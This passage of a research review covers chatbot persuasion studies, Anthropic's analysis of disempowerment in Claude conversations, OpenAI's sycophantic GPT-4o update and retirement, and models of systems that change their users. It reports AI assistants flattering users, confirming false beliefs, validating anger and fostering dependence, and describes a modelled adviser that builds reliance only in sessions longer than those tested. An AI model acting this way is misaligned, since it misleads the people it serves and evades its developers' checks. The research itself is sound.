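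Disclosing intent is also possible only when someone intended the language model to favour certain opinions. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model may do so by accident, in which case its developer would have no instructions to disclose.

### More persuasive than experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of laypeople, competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

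Randomly recruited laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 points. The 56 debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

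AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only matched debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell the two apart.

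In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. However, the chatbot wrote only 281 words in the median conversation, fewer than the AI in the later study wrote in an average message. If quantity is what persuades people, this chatbot should have had little advantage.

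### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated their opinions. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision made about four and a half months after the first.

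More of the effect remains over a shorter period. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect was left after one month. Teng and colleagues report that the effect on moral judgements didn't fade at all in two weeks. That would be surprising, and their 47 participants are too few to outweigh these larger studies. Still, an effect of 1.9 points after so long suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

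### Changes for the better

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used personalised conversations with GPT-4 to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories and followed up with participants for two months. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots presented the views of political groups, and the chatbots that defied participants' expectations of a group reduced polarisation. The paper cautions that people with entrenched views may not seek out such conversations.

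How far someone's opinion moved can't show whether a conversation harmed her. That depends partly on whether the claims were true and whether she knew the chatbot's purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. It is even harder to judge whether a changed value is a worse one. A warning that makes people resist propaganda might also make them resist an accurate correction, though Orchinik and Rand did not test this.

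### Assistants with no instructions to persuade

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to change people's minds or favour one side. The results are good evidence of what a campaign or company could do with a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of how an ordinary assistant affects someone who asks it for advice. The control chatbot in the study by Teng and colleagues had no instructions to persuade, but it didn't discuss moral questions either.

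AI can influence judgements without such instructions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a slightly biased AI system. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it increased their own bias. However, these were quick judgements about faces, so the result may not apply to moral convictions.

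*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions shifted people's writing towards Western norms. Indian participants described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. The suggestions changed what people wrote, which may or may not have affected what they thought.

Sycophancy may be the more likely influence in everyday use. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research reporting that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more often than other people judging the same situation, and that users trust them more than chatbots that don't flatter. The chatbot in Hong Kong instead argued against whatever view the participant had expressed.

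A study that reports only average opinions could miss the effects of flattery. Suppose one user rates their support for a policy at 70 out of 100 and a second user rates theirs at 30. If their assistants agree with them and their ratings move to 80 and 20, the average stays at 50 even though the users now disagree more.

### From one conversation to months of use

Laboratory results may overstate the effect of a single everyday conversation. Researchers often chose opinions that were likely to change. Teng and colleagues selected acts that people found moderately immoral, Jakesch and colleagues avoided a topic on which views were too entrenched, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Participants also had to give the conversation their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would engage for 14 minutes outside a study.

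Repetition could have the opposite effect. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by 10 points in the same direction and that 40% of the total shift remains a month later. After a single conversation, she is left with 4 points. If she has one every month, the shift just after each conversation grows from 10 points to 14 and then 15.6, and levels off at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7.

If she talks to the assistant so often that 80% remains between conversations, the limit is 50 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. It could be less persuasive if she grows tired of the arguments or hears better ones from friends, or more persuasive if she comes to trust the assistant more.

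None of these experiments measured the effect of months of regular use. A direct test would randomly assign people to different assistants, or to none, and track their opinions on the subjects they chose to discuss. Records of real conversations usually lack a comparison group, but they can show how often people ask an assistant to make a moral judgement for them.

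## A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to find out how often people let an assistant judge or decide for them. The conversations took place on Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025, and the paper came out in January 2026. Two of its four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic. Anthropic published results unflattering to its product, but outsiders cannot check them because the conversations are private.

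### What counts as disempowerment

The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. "Situationally" means within her current circumstances. A prisoner, for example, has few options but can still understand his position and act on what matters to him.

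Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her to put the local economy first, even though she cares more about the trees. Or she might be short of time and have it write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

This definition doesn't cover every change in behaviour or loss of skill. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values. An endoscopist who misses more adenomas without her software would arguably qualify, because she ends up with false beliefs about her patients.

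Transcripts seldom show what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what he understands about his illness. That power could harm the patient, depending on how the doctor uses it. The researchers called disempowerment "actualised" only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

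### How a model rated the conversations

The researchers used Clio, a tool in which language models read the conversations and people see only statistics and summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as pure coding help. That left 110,233, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of the three kinds of potential in these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis.

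The rating under the guide depends on the user's behaviour as well as Claude's. If a user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and Claude says yes, the potential for value judgement distortion is mild. It is severe if the user keeps asking for moral verdicts and trusts Claude's judgement above their own. Persistent requests for a verdict can earn a mild rating even when Claude responds appropriately. But the guide mostly exempts cases in which Claude endorses a moral view the user already holds. If a user's contempt for a colleague hardens because Claude keeps agreeing, the conversation could therefore get a rating of "none" for value judgements.

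To validate Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level for 74% of these 350 ratings and came within one level for 96%. Coming within one level is easy, because a rater who always answered "mild" would do so for every rating except "severe".

Fifty conversations are also too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate matters when the thing measured is rare. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in roughly 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those it read. If it wrongly gave that rating to only 0.5% of the conversations it read, nearly half of the 1,140 would be false alarms. In a separate test, the screening model made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their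 rates as precise.

### Rare in each conversation, common in total

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in a post about the study.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
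| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Each kind of severe potential appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If no conversation had more than one kind, the combined rate would be about 1 in 700.

The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject. It was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about health or about society and culture. It was below 1% in software development, which came up in around 40% of all conversations. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers signed up, even if Claude's relationship advice stayed the same.

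To illustrate the scale, Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found, about 76,000 conversations a day would involve severe potential for reality distortion, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The 100 million figure is not a count of Claude's traffic, and other chatbots may have different rates.

These are also numbers of conversations, not people. If severe potential for reality distortion occurred at random, someone who had two conversations a day would have about a 43% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. If it is concentrated among a few users, they would have many such conversations and most people would have none. Anthropic says that the patterns most often involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal matters, which suggests that it is concentrated. The study can't show how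 concentrated, because it analysed each conversation separately.

### What users asked for

In the most common form of reality distortion, Claude endorsed what the user already suspected. It seldom invented facts. Some users believed that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In conversations about value judgements, users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave confident verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. In conversations about actions, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours first.

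Users asked for most of this and rarely objected. That makes responsibility harder to assign than in the experiments where researchers told a chatbot to change people's minds.

Signs of actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and of actualised action distortion in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. One summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me", which is an illustration, not an exact quotation. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound because people may regret something without returning to tell Claude. That is plausible, but they had only a handful of real examples to check the ratings of actualised harm against.

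The study detected no actualised distortion of value judgements in the December conversations. A value shift would be especially hard to find by this method, because someone whose values had changed completely would no longer hold the earlier values that could make her regret following Claude's moral advice.

### The rise from 2024 to 2025

Anthropic keeps conversations for longer if users have rated them with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same severity ratings to about 564,000 of these conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal subjects became more common, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rates also went up within those subjects.

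The timing roughly matches the release of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase built up over several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. The researchers leave open several other explanations, such as users becoming more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people starting to leave feedback.

Better models could also have changed the sample by giving people less to complain about. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 300 complaints about faulty code and 50 conversations with disempowerment potential, or 5%. If the faults are fixed and the complaints disappear, the same 50 conversations make up about 7% of the remaining 700. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84% in a year, which is consistent with this explanation.

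It would be a ripple effect if users confided more because they had grown used to Claude, but not if the only change was in who leaves feedback. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. If so, a more flattering Claude is a less likely cause, but the data still can't distinguish a change in users' behavior from a change in who leaves feedback.

### Approval as a faulty signal

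Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall, for all three kinds of potential. A user who wants to hear that her partner is at fault may be grateful for a confident verdict, and she rates the conversation before living with the consequences.

Users gave below-average ratings to conversations in which Claude appeared to have led them to act or make judgments against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, though Anthropic presents it as a reversal. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. That result is more informative, because someone convinced of a false belief has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed it.

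The higher approval for flagged conversations suggests that users did not penalise them, but it doesn't prove that users prefer to be disempowered. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since flagged conversations were more common in the later months, when approval of all conversations was higher.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would correct the problem. A language model wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering. The researchers drew *N* replies at a time and had the preference model choose the best, so a larger *N* gave it more influence over the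 result.

Suppose that 30% of the replies are disempowering and *N* is 4. A preference model that always avoided such replies would be forced to choose one only if all four were disempowering, which happens in

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

of draws. One that always chose them would do so whenever at least one was available, in

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

of draws. A model with no leaning either way would stay at 30%, however large *N* became.

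The real preference model behaved much like the neutral one. It sometimes favoured the disempowering reply, as a model choosing at random would, and giving it more influence did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The prompts were artificial, and Opus sometimes judged similar replies differently. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect ordinary preference training to remove the problem.

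A preference model like this one would therefore let the disempowering replies through, and training on raw thumbs-up ratings might reward them. Users' ratings similarly misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew. Asking users again weeks later could reveal regret, but not false beliefs they still hold. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

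*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), which cites the Claude study, uses a mathematical model to show another reason that length of use matters. In the model, an adviser earns approval in each round and can use some of its messages to make the user more reliant. It gains from this only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy is to build reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen, so a developer who tested only the shorter sessions would find nothing wrong. The result concerns an ideal adviser that plans ahead, and it is not evidence that Claude behaves this way.

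### Choosing to defer

One can object that these users know what they want. People ask doctors which medicine to take and friends what to write to an ex. A man who knows he sends angry messages may act more in line with his values if he lets Claude write a calmer one. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself and accept that the approval ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

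However, their ratings do not distinguish the two. Regular delegation of important decisions counts as moderate or severe potential under the guide, whether or not the outcome suits the person. The objection is therefore strong against the figures for value judgements and actions, but weaker against those for reality distortion, because a user who asks whether her neighbours are spying on her wants the truth and has not agreed to be misled.

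The objection has some support from Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. They studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and found that people's use depends on how much control over their lives they feel they gain. But that feeling can be mistaken. For example, someone who thinks Claude has helped him uncover a conspiracy may feel more capable.

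The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that Claude made anyone worse off. A woman who asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend, who could have been just as quick to say yes. The researchers make no causal claim and recommend interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow users across several conversations.

*Who's in Charge?* later appeared as a poster at ICML 2026. The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could compare assistants from different companies. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches the aims of an AI literacy course to the study's categories but does not repeat its measurements. The matches are closest for the three kinds of distortion and fewer for attachment and dependence, because the course dealt more with mistakes in using AI than with emotional ties to it. The matches are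 not evidence that the course works, and the author warns that the comparison was made after reading the Claude study and may be too neat.

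## GPT-4o, its users and its withdrawal

Eight months before the conversations in the Claude study, users' approval helped persuade OpenAI to release a version of GPT-4o that flattered them. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), kept it as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, as it recounts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives in every conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode,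 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI runs each new version on fixed sets of questions that test mathematics, coding, personality and other things. Its safety tests mainly check whether the model might help malicious users, but also cover subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talk to the model. Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, their preferences and how they use it.

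The April update did well on fixed test questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each reply as

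(1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user ratings,

and a candid reply gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. With *w* at 0.1, the candid reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. With *w* at 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The balance tips when *w* passes one third, even though neither signal has changed its opinion of either reply. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

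The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them.

The update was misaligned by OpenAI's own standard from the day of its release. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The flattery can therefore be explained without the ripple effect trap. But OpenAI's tests had not kept up with a change in how people used ChatGPT. The company wrote that "AI and society have co-evolved" and acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice,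 which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. The company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, though people who depend on an assistant may stay satisfied with it.

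### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI already had some evidence on dependence. A month before the flattering update, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described a trial of GPT-4o that the company had run with the MIT Media Lab. According to The New York Times, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before the trial. In May, it admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release tests.

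In the trial, researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of subject. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial, after adjustment for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They also scored higher on compulsive use and on emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

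However, participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT. A bad month might have led someone both to use it more often and to become lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The features the researchers assigned had mixed effects. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but this advantage shrank with heavier use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence, so a company that monitors only emotional conversations may miss some people who come to rely on its chatbot.

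The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations indicating heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. That would be 750,000 of the previous spring's 500 million weekly users.

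### Flattering advice after a quarrel

Flattery from a chatbot can also affect how a user treats other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

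In two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes, chosen because GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. They read either a reply that approved of what they had done or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In a third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who did not.

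| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with advice said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. People also rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Neither the tone of the reply nor its stated source made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

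The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. In the live conversations, no outsider had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone reconciled. But the findings suggest why a flattering assistant can keep its users while making their disputes harder to settle.

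### Removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. During the launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI gave the model back to paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), or within days, according to Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

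OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, did better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, and gave over 25% fewer inadequate replies in mental health emergencies. Restoring GPT-4o therefore meant bringing back behaviour that OpenAI considered worse.

OpenAI then changed what subscribers got when they selected GPT-4o. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In October, OpenAI updated its default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that the update led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI set those standards and measured the improvement itself.

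On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back earlier because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It also said that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more creative help and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not reverse the decision this time, although #keep4o posts reached their highest level in Wu's records around the retirement.

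### What the protesters wanted

Two collections of posts on X show what people said they had lost. Lai examined 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described it as part of the writer's work or routine. Some posts did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories. One person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Another wrote that it had been "my safe haven".

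Many users complained about how OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Paying customers objected that the company had taken away their choice of model, and some compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent. Others thought GPT-5 was worse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and an English-speaking user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

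Wu's collection is larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 22,900 of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes in it. A post could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
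| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts. Wu has so far published only preliminary checks of how it classified the reasons, based on 200 posts and one human coder. The shares are also calculated from posts, not people, and the average account wrote almost ten posts, so a few very attached users could have a large influence on the table.

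### How attachment limited the correction

In April, OpenAI could undo its mistake within days by restoring the version people had used the week before. By August, some users had spent more than a year learning how GPT-4o responded, building it into their work or confiding in it. They lost something when it was replaced that a new user would not have lost. They complained, including some paying customers, and OpenAI restored the model and made its successors warmer. This was a ripple effect, because the deployed system had changed its users in a way that made the system harder to change.

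The same process can bias the tests for a replacement. Suppose that 100 new users try a warm model and a more reserved one, and 50 prefer each. After a year with the warm model, 20 of the 50 who preferred the reserved one have grown used to the warm one and now prefer it. An A/B test would now favour the warm model by 70 to 30, although neither model has improved. The company would need to test new users as a baseline to tell how much of the preference comes from habit.

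Wu's collection of posts also provides direct evidence that some users opposed corrections. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 21% were calls for OpenAI to stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour, such as model switching or new safety restrictions. Some of these users may have had good reason to object, because a filter that reacts to any mention of sadness can interrupt a harmless conversation.

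But users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement by only about six months, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was mainly trying to correct a harm. In its January announcement, the company cited low use and better replacements and did not mention dependence. The posts also don't establish that users' values shifted. People may have wanted warmth from a chatbot all along and realized only in August that they could lose it.

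Making the successors warmer also did not necessarily mean returning to flattery. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, approval had much the same effect on people's judgements whether the tone was machine-like or warm. A developer could therefore try to keep the friendly tone that users missed while making the model readier to disagree with them. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 managed this.

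### Whether the protest was evidence of harm

Some observers saw the protest as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who argued that users' attachment to a model is a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. In a November 2025 post that Wu quotes, an OpenAI employee known online as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon.

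The concern is reasonable, because users who depend on a harmful product may be the least willing to give it up. But people also protest when they lose a good doctor or a tool their business relies on. If every protest counts as a symptom of dependence, users have no way to show that a model did them good. Many resented being treated as patients, and in Wu's collection, 13% of posts that made a specific demand objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded, or to similar stigma.

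Users' accounts of benefit deserve weight, especially when they describe something concrete, such as finished work or help through a bad period. But they can't settle whether GPT-4o was good for its users, since Cheng and colleagues found that people trust and prefer the flattering replies that make them less willing to apologise. GPT-4o may also have both helped and harmed the same person, for example by supporting her through a bereavement and then encouraging her to break with her sister.

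Nobody knows how many people belong in each group. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% covers attachment to ChatGPT in general and doesn't separate people who benefited from those who suffered. Its figure of 0.1% for GPT-4o's remaining users is hard to interpret because only paying subscribers could select a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure is also a daily one, so it leaves out people who used GPT-4o only on other days. Posts on X don't help with the count either, because they come from people who chose to protest in public.

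OpenAI could have surveyed GPT-4o's regular users before the retirement on 13 February and again some months later, to see whether they became lonelier, recovered or moved on, and compared them with similar subscribers who used other models. It mentions no such study in its posts about the retirement. According to Wu, on 17 February 2026 OpenAI also stopped offering software developers the version of GPT-4o that tracked ChatGPT, which makes outside research harder. Developers can still use some other versions, but the latest fixed one dates from November 2024, before the flattering update and the protests.

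## Two mathematical models of systems that change their users

Companies often keep an AI system up to date by retraining it on recent data from its users. If people came to prefer warm replies because they had spent a year with GPT-4o, their ratings would partly reflect what OpenAI had already given them. Two mathematical models describe this kind of feedback. In one, a system's predictions affect the outcomes it predicts. In the other, an assistant learns its user's values while influencing them. We can't use either model to determine how much real people change, but both help us identify tests that would miss the change.

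### Predictions that affect what happens

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because people would act on any forecast published with enough authority and so change the outcome. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a reply from the 1950s by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote and voters react to it. If a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the vote, at least one forecast would come true if published.

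If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose an app forecasts how full a road will be, and every driver avoids the road if the forecast is 50% or more and takes it otherwise. A forecast of 50% or more leaves the road empty and a lower one fills it, so every forecast is wrong.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to machine learning, where a system makes separate predictions about many people. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

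Each predictor the bank might use produces its own pattern of applicants and outcomes, which Perdomo and colleagues call the distribution it induces. *D*(*t*) denotes the data that result from using predictor *t*, and *L*(*t*, *D*) denotes the average error of *t* on data *D*. A predictor *s* is stable if no other predictor has a lower error on the data *s* produces, meaning that *L*(*s*, *D*(*s*)) ≤ *L*(*t*, *D*(*s*)) for every *t*. Retraining on those data would return *s* again. A predictor is optimal if it has the lowest value of *L*(*t*, *D*(*t*)), where each candidate is evaluated on the data its own use would produce.

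### A bank with two kinds of applicant

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same numbers can describe the bank. Let *x* be +1 for applicants with irregular incomes and −1 for those with steady incomes. The bank predicts that an applicant will default with probability 1/2 + *t*·*x*, so *t* measures how far its predictions separate the two groups. The true probability is

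1/2 + (*m* + *e*·*t*)*x*,

where *m* is the part of the difference that doesn't depend on the predictions, and *e* is the strength of their effect. Take *m* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.3. Raising an applicant's predicted risk by 10 percentage points then raises her actual risk by 3 points.

Suppose the bank starts by predicting 50% for everyone. Of the applicants with irregular incomes, 60% default, so the bank retrains and sets *t* to 0.1. It now charges them more, and 63% default. The next round of retraining sets *t* to 0.13, and the one after that to 0.139. The process settles where the prediction matches the outcome, at *t* = *m* + *e*·*t*, which gives

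*t* = *m*/(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.143.

This is the stable point, but another predictor has a lower error. For an applicant whose true probability of default is *p* and whose predicted probability is *q*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects uncertainty about who will default, and is largest when *p* is 50%. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. With the bank's formulas for *p* and *q*, the total comes to 1/4 − 2*m*·*t* + (1 − 2*e*)*t*², which is lowest at

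*t* = *m*/(1 − 2*e*) = 0.25.

| | Stable predictor (*t* = 0.143) | Optimal predictor (*t* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular income: predicted default | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Irregular income: actual default | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Steady income: predicted default | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| Steady income: actual default | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Average squared error | 0.2296 | 0.2250 |

The optimal predictor gets both groups' probabilities wrong. It still has the lower error because it pushes the groups further apart, which makes each applicant's outcome easier to predict.

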